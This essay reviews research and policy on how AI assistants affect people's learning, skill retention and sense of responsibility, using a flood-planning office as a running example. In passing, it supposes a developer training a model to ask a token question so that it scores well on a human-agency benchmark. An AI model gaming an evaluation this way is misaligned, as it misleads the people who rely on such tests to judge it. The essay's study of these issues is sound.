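An ordinary chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it, and randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and another about a week later. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second. They also wrote better essays without help a week later.

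The Turkish pupils could copy the answers to exercises meant to teach them, whereas the undergraduates mostly asked the chatbot to explain concepts. Students with AI also spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. About 9 per cent of AI users mainly had the chatbot do the work. This group's first essays earned higher marks than those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later did not. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so the more interested ones may have used it better. The same may be true of the people in Liu and colleagues' trial who asked for hints and did about as well as those who never had AI.

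*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of purpose-built designs, a trial of 7,200 students that encouraged instructors to build AI tools for their own courses. The instructors made coaches that ask questions, tutors for exam practice, and simulated people whom students could interview about a business problem. Classes were randomly assigned to start immediately or wait a term.

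On exams without AI, classes with the new tools gained an average of 0.26 standard deviations more than classes still waiting for them. That would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be tiny or large. Unlike the Turkish experiment, this trial suggests that AI can improve unaided performance, not just avoid harming it.

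The trial was too small to show which designs worked. Some of the gain may also have come from instructors rethinking their courses, which the trial may have led them to do more than they otherwise would have. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem before getting an answer, but this wasn't always easy to enforce. One instructor rewrote the AI's instructions several times, and it still gave away answers to the discussion questions.

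Two other experiments tested tutors that respond to a mistake by asking questions. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), such a tutor led people to the right answer after 64 per cent of their errors. On later questions about the same material, they scored 9 percentage points higher than people who had received only explanations, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. They did no better on other questions. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a study in British classrooms, human tutors supervised an AI that drafted questions for pupils. These pupils got the first question of the next unit right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils whose human tutor had no AI, though the margins of error overlap.

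The deputy could therefore probably learn from a tool that makes him try first, but his boss may be able to learn even from finished drafts. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers may have known enough to see why a draft was good. But in the customer support study, beginners gained the most while using the assistant, so experience doesn't have the same effect in every job.

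### Deciding before seeing the advice

When a flood is coming, the officer needs a good plan more than a chance to learn. Designers have looked for ways to keep people thinking while they get advice, which they call "cognitive forcing". One of the simplest is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the tool's.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, reviews evidence that in one-off decisions, withholding information or requiring people to commit to an answer first has reduced automation bias more reliably than adding explanations. But three methods of this kind failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

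In an influential early experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), forcing people to think reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. But people often found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome, according to a summary in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

Committing first doesn't guarantee learning either. In a 2022 study by Gajos and Mamykina, people made decisions about nutrition and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation. Their final decisions improved, but they didn't learn from the help. The method might still preserve an existing skill, since an officer who writes her own forecast is practising, whatever she does afterwards. It would also give the county a record of her unaided forecasts. After 30 storms, the county could compare them with what the river did and see whether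 she was getting worse.

Writing down a probability before seeing the tool's answer takes seconds, but drafting a whole evacuation plan first can take hours. As a compromise, the officer could write down three things before opening the tool's draft: which building will take longest to empty, which road she trusts least and whom she would move first. If the draft differs on any of them, she knows which parts to check.

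A weaker version is to make help slower or more expensive. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, reports that people asked for AI help more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though people who were already struggling probably asked more. The study recommends delays, partial hints and a first attempt without help. Delaying help could be dangerous when the river is rising, even if it is harmless in a puzzle.

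### Questions about a drafted plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing methods on plans, so their experiment is especially relevant to planning tools. In the main study, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a step-by-step plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions. Others had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. Some did both, and a control group did neither.

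Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task feel more demanding. People rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have picked the less effective design. Asking both kinds of question may have been useless or even harmful, so adding questions doesn't necessarily make people think more.

In the flood office, asking the officer about assumptions might lead her to notice that the plan allows too little time to evacuate the nursing home. Asking her what would happen if a bridge closed could help her prepare for a closure, but she could answer well without noticing that the nursing home needs more time.

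The study used writing tasks and didn't test whether people later planned better without AI or felt more responsible for the result. People also answered the questions only a few times, and an officer who sees the same question in her fiftieth flood may click through it.

### Reasons without a recommendation

A more drastic approach is to give people the reasons without the recommendation. Explanations that accompany a recommendation often fail to reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which they did so only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Gajos and Mamykina found that people who saw only an explanation, and had to reach their own conclusion, made better decisions and learned. They suggested that having only the explanation made people think harder about it.

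The officer's forecasting tool could show her that the upstream gauge is rising by a foot an hour and that the road flooded in four of ten similar storms, without recommending whether to close the road. But withholding a recommendation is a drawback when the tool is better than the person at combining the evidence. If it can predict the crest more accurately than she can, residents are safer when she sees its prediction. Showing only the evidence makes more sense for choosing whom to evacuate first, because the tool can supply travel times but people have to decide whose needs take priority.

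A related design sets out the evidence for and against each option. It might show the officer that the river road is faster but floods early, and that the hill road is safer but has room for fewer buses. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares several designs of this kind, including one that lets people explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. It separately measures how well people tell two situations apart and how readily they say yes, because a design can change the second without changing overall accuracy.

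Suppose two officers each face 100 storms, half of which cause floods. One warns residents before 45 of the 50 floods but also gives 15 false alarms. The other warns before 35 floods and gives 5 false alarms. Both are right 80 times, but one misses 5 floods and the other misses 15. The usual measure of this tendency is:

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of floods an officer warns about, F is the share of harmless storms she warns about, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The cautious officer scores −0.38 and the reluctant one +0.38. A county that looked only at accuracy would rate the designs that produced these two officers as equally good.

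Listing arguments on both sides could create a bias of its own. If the tool always gives three points for and three against, a bad route can look nearly as sensible as a good one.

### Coaching instead of telling

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have argued that a tool should build people's skills rather than make them dependent on it. Their evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real. In three sessions, participants rated some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then rated new items alone.

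The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15 points lower in the fourth week than at the start of the study. Accuracy at the beginning of each session fell by about 7 points, which could be due to chance. People may have become tired or briefly dependent during a session and partly recovered before the next. The study had no group without AI, so the decline could also have other causes, such as harder items.

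The evidence for coaching comes from people's conversations with the chatbot. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse with its help but better on fake items afterwards (correlations of −0.18 and 0.29). When it argued the opposite side, they tended to do worse both during and after the conversation, though it did this with only six people. In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry calls the choice between asking and telling "a trade-off between speed and effort".

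These correlations are weak evidence. The researchers sorted conversations into 21 strategies and tested many of them against several outcomes, so a few would look important by chance. They also didn't assign anyone to a coaching chatbot. The tutoring experiments support the idea better, because some randomly assigned people to a tutor that asked questions.

A flood office could avoid much of the trade-off by coaching its officers after the flood. The next morning, the tool could prompt the officer to explain why she kept the river road open for an extra hour, then show her when the water reached it. She would learn from her own decision without making residents wait during the flood.

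Such feedback should cover her judgement as well as the tool's. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente with 289 medical students. Some learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right, while others received only the AI's advice, with or without its confidence. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that what students learned about diagnosis depended on the form of support. But the right answer was "positive" in every case that tested this, so students could have improved their scores just by saying "positive" more often.

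### How much practice is enough

Aviation's main remedy for fading skills is practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable, such as when their workload is low. Bastani and colleagues cite the alert as a precedent for limiting reliance on AI. The equivalent for the officer would be to plan for minor floods herself and use the tool for major ones.

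The simple model of skill given earlier shows how much practice she might need. If she wants her skill to settle at S, the share of cases she has to handle without the tool is:

p = dS / (dS + g(1 − S))

Here g is again her rate of gain from unaided cases and d her rate of loss from aided ones. With the same invented values, g = 0.10 and d = 0.02, she would need to handle about 44 per cent of cases unaided to keep her skill at 0.8, and 64 per cent to keep it at 0.9.

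Handling 44 per cent of real floods without the tool would harm residents by making her evacuation times less accurate. If her times are off by three hours without the tool and one hour with it, the average error rises from one hour to 1.9 hours.

Simulated floods could let the officer practise with less risk to residents, but the exercises would take up her working hours. Suppose the county has eight floods a year, and an exercise teaches her half as much as a real flood that she plans herself. All three of these schedules would keep her skill at 0.8.

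| Schedule | Real floods a year without the tool | Exercises a year |
|---|---|---|
| Real floods only | 3.6 | None |
| Two minor floods and some exercises | 2 | 5.6 |
| Exercises only | None | 12.8 |

With about one exercise a month, she could use the tool in every real flood. If exercises taught her only a quarter as much as real floods, she would need about 26 a year, so it would be worth measuring how much people learn from exercises before relying on them.

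In about 44 per cent of real floods, she could also write her own plan before opening the tool's draft. If that taught her as much as working without the tool, she would get the practice and residents would still get the better plan. She would need enough warning to do the work twice, which she may have for a slow river flood but not for a flash flood.

The model counts cases and ignores the calendar, so a county with one flood in five years would still need regular exercises.

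The colonoscopy studies don't show that working without AI half the time is enough to preserve doctors' skill. The Japanese centre had the tool in half of its rooms, and its doctors' unaided detection didn't fall. The Polish doctors' unaided detection did fall, although they also worked without AI in nearly half of the examinations analysed after it arrived. If that fall was a real loss of skill, regular unaided work didn't prevent it.

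Trainees may need more protection than experts. Tsim and colleagues propose reserving some medical tasks for trainees to do with a human expert and without AI, either because the tasks require ethical or personal judgement or because trainees would lose too much learning if AI did them. They offer this as a framework for researchers to test. In the flood office, the deputy and the officer might always work out the order of evacuation together, without AI.

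### Keeping the decision someone's own

A skilled officer can still come to see the plan as the software's rather than her own. Designs that preserve her skill therefore also need arrangements that keep the decision hers.

One design is to name the person who makes each decision. Before the flood season, the county could record that the officer chooses the routes and the manager decides when to open the school. This would make it harder for each to assume that the other was checking. But the people named need the power to reject the plan and enough time to read it, or naming them only makes them easier to blame.

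Another design requires users to record their reasons. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), most commercial AI writing tools let users accept all suggestions at once. In its experiment, students had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions separately, and some also had to write a brief justification each time. An evacuation plan can contain hundreds of decisions, so the officer should have to explain only the few that matter most, such as who leaves last. She should write the explanations herself, because reasons drafted by the tool would not show what she was thinking. If the plan goes wrong, she can give residents the reasons she had at the time.

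The officer should also have more than one real option. In the drone experiment, people who had two actions to choose from felt about as responsible as those who had six, so two plans may be enough if both are workable and differ in something that matters. For example, one plan could move the nursing home's residents first, and the other could start with the street where many small children live. But comparing good plans takes time, and she may choose the worse one.

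Stating priorities in words could also help, as spelling out instructions did in the dice experiments. An officer who has to type "the nursing home may wait until midnight" will find it harder to ignore what she is asking for than one who moves a slider towards "fastest".

None of these experiments measured assisted performance, later unaided performance and felt responsibility together, so we don't yet know whether any design preserves all three. A county shouldn't adopt every design at once, because Ghosh and colleagues found that combining prompts can backfire. It could use them at different times: a quick estimate before each forecast, questions about assumptions and a choice of plans during a flood, coaching afterwards, and exercises through the winter.

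| Design | Benefit kept | Loss avoided | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor that gives hints | Much better results during practice | Lower unaided scores | Slower work, and someone has to prepare solutions | Good for students, little for experienced workers |
| Own judgement first | Full advice afterwards | Automatic acceptance, and perhaps lost practice | Doing some of the work twice | Mixed, with a clear failure in psychiatric risk decisions |
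| Questions about a plan's assumptions | A drafted plan | Over-reliance on the draft | Extra steps that users may come to ignore | One experiment, on writing tasks |
| Explanation without a recommendation | Better decisions than with no help | Failure to learn | Lower accuracy where the tool judges better | Limited, from decisions about nutrition |
| Evidence for and against each option | Relevant facts in one place | Unthinking acceptance of one answer | Reading time, and weak options may look strong | Weak |
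| Coaching dialogue | Some of the gain in accuracy | Dependence on the tool's answers | Slower and perhaps less accurate help | Weak for the news study, better for tutoring |
| Scheduled unaided practice | Full help in most or all real cases | Skill lost through disuse | About 13 exercises a year in the example | Established in aviation, unproven for AI advice |
| Named decider, recorded reasons and real options | The tool's analysis and drafts | Weaker felt responsibility and answerability | Time, paperwork and more exposure to blame | One simulation for options, mostly argument for the rest |

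## Will organisations, developers and lawmakers choose those designs?

In the earlier example, the county needed about 13 exercises a year to keep its officer's planning skill at 0.8. Whoever approves the budget sees the cost of those exercises at once but may never see the benefit, so a design can work well and still attract few buyers.

### Who pays for a lost skill

A tool that saves time benefits its buyer from the first week. The loss of skill appears years later, and part of the harm falls on residents, future employers and other counties that might have borrowed an expert planner. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole economies.

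Suppose, using invented figures, that each exercise costs the county $1,500 in staff time, so 13 of them cost $19,500 a year. Suppose also that the planning tool fails during a serious flood about once in 20 years, and that an officer in good practice would then prevent $2 million of harm. The exercises would prevent an average of $100,000 of harm a year. But if residents and their insurers bear 90 per cent of the harm, the exercises save the county only $10,000 a year, about half of what they cost. The county would save money overall only if it bore more than 19.5 per cent of the harm.

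The county manager has even less to gain. If he leaves in four years, there is about an 81 per cent chance that no such failure will happen before then. A conscientious manager would count the residents' losses as well as the county's, but he would have to defend the exercises to a council that has watched the tool work perfectly for years.

Developers have a related problem, because users tend to prefer direct answers. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people gave higher ratings to the less effective kind of question. Claude's users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that put their autonomy at risk. If a county compares planning tools in a half-hour demonstration, one that produces a finished plan will probably look better than one that first asks the officer which road she trusts least.

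Developers sometimes remove things that might hold people's attention. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's notices of a March update that reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…" and an October update that made answers on its free and Go plans less flattering. But users can notice flattery and complain about it more easily than they can notice a decline in their own planning skills, so they are less likely to demand a tool that prevents that decline.

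### Where somebody already pays

The best argument against this pessimism is that organisations already spend a lot to maintain people's ability to work without aids where failure would have serious consequences. Airline pilots must pass regular simulator checks that include engine failures. Operators of American nuclear reactors take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years. Insurers of private jets often require pilots to train in a simulator annually. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, although it had no commercial reason to.

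In aviation and nuclear power, accidents are expensive and highly visible, and regulators and insurers can insist on a test whether or not the airline or power company thinks practice is worth the money. A regulator can withdraw a licence, and an insurer can refuse cover.

The reply is much weaker for hiring. A company that rejects a good candidate because of a flawed rubric will probably never find out, so no insurer will ask whether its recruiters can still assess people without AI. The flood office falls between these cases. A failed evacuation would be obvious, but one might happen only once in a generation, and nobody in the example requires the officer to prove that she can plan by hand.

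An insurer could change that. If one insurer bore half of the harm in the example, the exercises would save it $50,000 a year on average. It could pay for all of them and still save money, if it could check that they were working. If 20 insurers shared the same half equally, each would save only $2,500 a year, and none would have enough reason to pay for the exercises on its own.

Professional bodies could also set a standard for skills, as they do for doctors, but their motives are mixed. An association of emergency planners might demand skills that the public needs, or skills that mainly protect its members' jobs. A fair standard would test whether planners can handle the failures that are likely to matter, such as a broken gauge, and would not test skills they are unlikely to need, such as long division.

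### What developers tell their assistants to do

A vendor might build the county's planning tool on a general model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Both companies publish documents about how they want their models to behave, including how much the models should let people depend on them.

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its general-purpose models, and the company uses it in training them. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

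Anthropic also compares healthy dependence on AI to trusting a good doctor or an encyclopedia. People can't easily check everything these sources tell them, but the trust is appropriate if the sources are reliable and people would trust them less if they became less reliable. By this standard, the flood officer doesn't need to be able to write a plan herself, but someone has to keep measuring how well the tool performs, or the county would go on trusting it after it got worse.

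Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, partly because an assistant that nudges millions of people towards its own views could make their opinions more alike. But Anthropic also considers unhelpfulness harmful and warns Claude against being paternalistic. If someone needs an evacuation plan at two in the morning, an assistant that insists on teaching them how to write one would be misapplying Anthropic's guidance.

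OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It revised the Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the revised Spec, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

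Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the Spec in which a person comparing job offers has previously mentioned that she values predictable hours. The model may use that priority if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. The same approach would help with the planning tool discussed earlier, which ranks plans by people evacuated per hour. If the tool stated that criterion at the top of the page, the officer could object to it before she saw the scores.

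OpenAI and Anthropic agree on a good deal, including that their models should consider what a person would want on reflection as well as what she literally asks for. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi says they differ more in method, with OpenAI using principles and rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to show what the model should do in hard cases. A hard case for the flood office would be an officer who urgently needs a complete plan while her deputy, who has never made one, is sitting beside her.

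Neither approach fully deals with losses that fall on other people. The officer might think carefully about her dependence on the planning tool and endorse it because it makes her job easier and she retires in three years, but her residents might disagree. Anthropic asks Claude to consider third parties and society, but its test for acceptable reliance is whether the user would endorse it. A vendor could use either company's model to build a tool that makes the deputy try first, but the county would have to want one and ask for it.

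The published rules are also statements of intent, so someone has to test the assistants to find out how they behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution, which doesn't fully apply to some specialised models. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec.

### Testing whether assistants support human agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this, *HumanAgencyBench*. It measures whether an assistant:

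- asks for missing information before answering;
- avoids trying to change the user's values;
- corrects false claims that would mislead the user;
- leaves important decisions to the user;
- helps a user who wants to learn, instead of just giving the answer;
- keeps appropriate social boundaries.

Language models wrote the simulated users' messages and scored the assistants' replies. The assistants' support for human agency was low to moderate overall, with large differences between developers and between the six behaviours. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding attempts to change users' values. More capable models were not consistently better, so developers can't assume that making their models more capable will also make them support agency more.

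The mixed result for Anthropic shows why an average score is hard to interpret. A county that wants to train its deputy should care most about support for learning, while a service for people in distress should care more about social boundaries. The six aims can also conflict. If the officer proposes to evacuate a poor district last because its residents "never complain", an assistant that objects might be pushing her to change her values or helping her notice an unfair assumption. People would disagree about which, so the score a model gives that reply depends on whose view it applies.

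The benchmark also can't measure changes in skill, because its users are simulated. It shows how an assistant responds to a message, not whether a real person can plan better after a year of such responses. The guided tutor in Turkey would probably have scored well on support for learning, yet its users did no better in the exam than pupils without AI. The benchmark's scores also describe 2025 models, which developers have since replaced.

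The test is still useful because developers can run it on every new model, which they couldn't do with a two-year trial. But they could train a model to ask a token question before giving the answer, which might raise the model's score without making users think.

### What European law requires of the person in charge

Lawmakers can require designs that the market doesn't reward. The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and prioritising emergency dispatches. If the flood officer's county were in the EU, a planning tool that decided which streets rescue crews should reach first might qualify as high-risk, but one that only predicted the river's height probably would not.

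Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret the output correctly, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. An employer would have difficulty meeting these requirements if it put an untrained assistant in charge of approving the output, or if its managers punished staff every time they departed from it.

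However, the Act doesn't define how much competence is necessary. It doesn't require the officer to show that she can still write an evacuation plan, or the county to measure how many wrong plans she catches. It also sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation. The trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that being aware of automation bias may not protect her from it.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as facial images. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A similar rule for evacuation plans would cost more, and the second reviewer would help less if both reviewers had learned the job from the same software.

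These duties also do not start until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay gives organisations time to train reviewers, but a deputy who joined in the summer of 2026 could work with the tool for well over a year before the law required anyone to consider whether he was competent to oversee it.

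### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of an older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Even under a contract or with consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

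The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule easily by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information about its methods and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

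The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. If only the lender's final step had counted as the decision, the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would have had no duty to tell her.

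Suppose a European county pays a company to score disabled residents by how urgently they need transport in a flood. An officer then sends a vehicle to almost everyone who scores above 60 and almost nobody who scores below. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score could count as the decision even though the officer signs every order, and the company couldn't avoid responsibility simply by calling the score advice.

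The ruling doesn't specify how often a person has to depart from a score before the score stops being decisive. Counting departures would be a poor test anyway, because an officer who examines each case carefully may agree with an excellent tool 98 times out of 100, while a careless one could reverse five decisions at random to look independent. It would be better to ask what the officer knew beyond the score, how much time she had, and whether she could have acted on a different conclusion.

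California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions has a similar problem. It addresses the clearest abuse, in which software dismisses a worker without anyone considering the case. But a manager who approves 40 dismissals in an hour is technically part of each decision. Such a ban will help workers much more if employers have to show that the manager examined the evidence and had the power to reject the dismissal.

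### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and found that they generally asked people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests people are bad at this. An agency could then justify a flawed or controversial tool by pointing out that an official had the last word. If the tool caused harm, the agency and its vendor could blame the official for failing to stop it.

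OpenAI offers approved organisations a free classifier that scores images for possible child sexual abuse material, so that trained reviewers can look at the most urgent ones first. OpenAI states in a release note that the classifier "does not replace human judgment" and that the organisations remain responsible for reviewing results and deciding what to do. This is reasonable in that reviewers can consider evidence that the classifier lacks. But if the classifier gives a real case a very low score that puts it at the bottom of a long queue, blaming the reviewers would be an example of what Green fears.

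Green wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm to help make a decision, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and could reject the proposal.

For the flood office, this would mean testing officers before buying the tool. The county would have to show that the officers removed more errors than they added, or that the errors they caught were especially harmful. If the county couldn't show either, the council might reject the tool or use it only for bus timetables.

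The best reply to Green is that institutions fail too, and that a review before adoption can't catch a fault that develops two years later. Staff at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline corrected some of the effects of a fault that nobody had planned for. Australia's cabinet considered a proposal for Robodebt that concealed the legal problem. Green could answer that a public review would have given outsiders a chance to find it. Still, an official who can reject a bad result offers some protection when the institution has made a mistake.

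Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions, so the two sides are closer than they may seem. They disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Most oversight rules let an agency assume that its reviewers are effective until something goes wrong, whereas Green would make it show this first. His approach seems better where wrong decisions can ruin lives, as with benefits or custody of children. But small counties might go without a useful flood tool because they couldn't afford a study of how well their reviewers use it. A state government could reduce the cost by testing each tool once, with officers from several counties.

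### Giving more people a reason to prevent harm

Liability law could make developers and agencies care more about whether oversight works. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, argue that the law produces a bad result if it holds the nearest operator liable just for being nearest. They propose that several parties share liability, because developers, buyers and users each have some influence over the technology but none controls all of it. One version would presume each party involved liable unless it could prove it had no duty of care.

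They also suggest partial duties that match what each party can do. For example, a data supplier that notices strange readings from a gauge might have to warn the county, even if it can't repair the gauge. Someone who profits from a technology could bear some responsibility because they profit from it. This would address the mismatch between private gains and shared losses more directly than a rule about reviewers would.

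In the earlier figures, the county would gain enough to pay for the exercises if it bore more than 19.5 per cent of the harm. A liability rule could make it bear that much, but if six parties shared the harm equally, each would bear about 16.7 per cent and none would gain enough to pay for the exercises alone. They would have to share the cost, for example through a contract in which the developer supplies simulated floods and the county supplies the officer's time. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could discourage innovation and may leave some gaps. A developer that feared lawsuits might stop selling to small counties, or might add warnings to every page of a plan, which an officer would soon learn to ignore.
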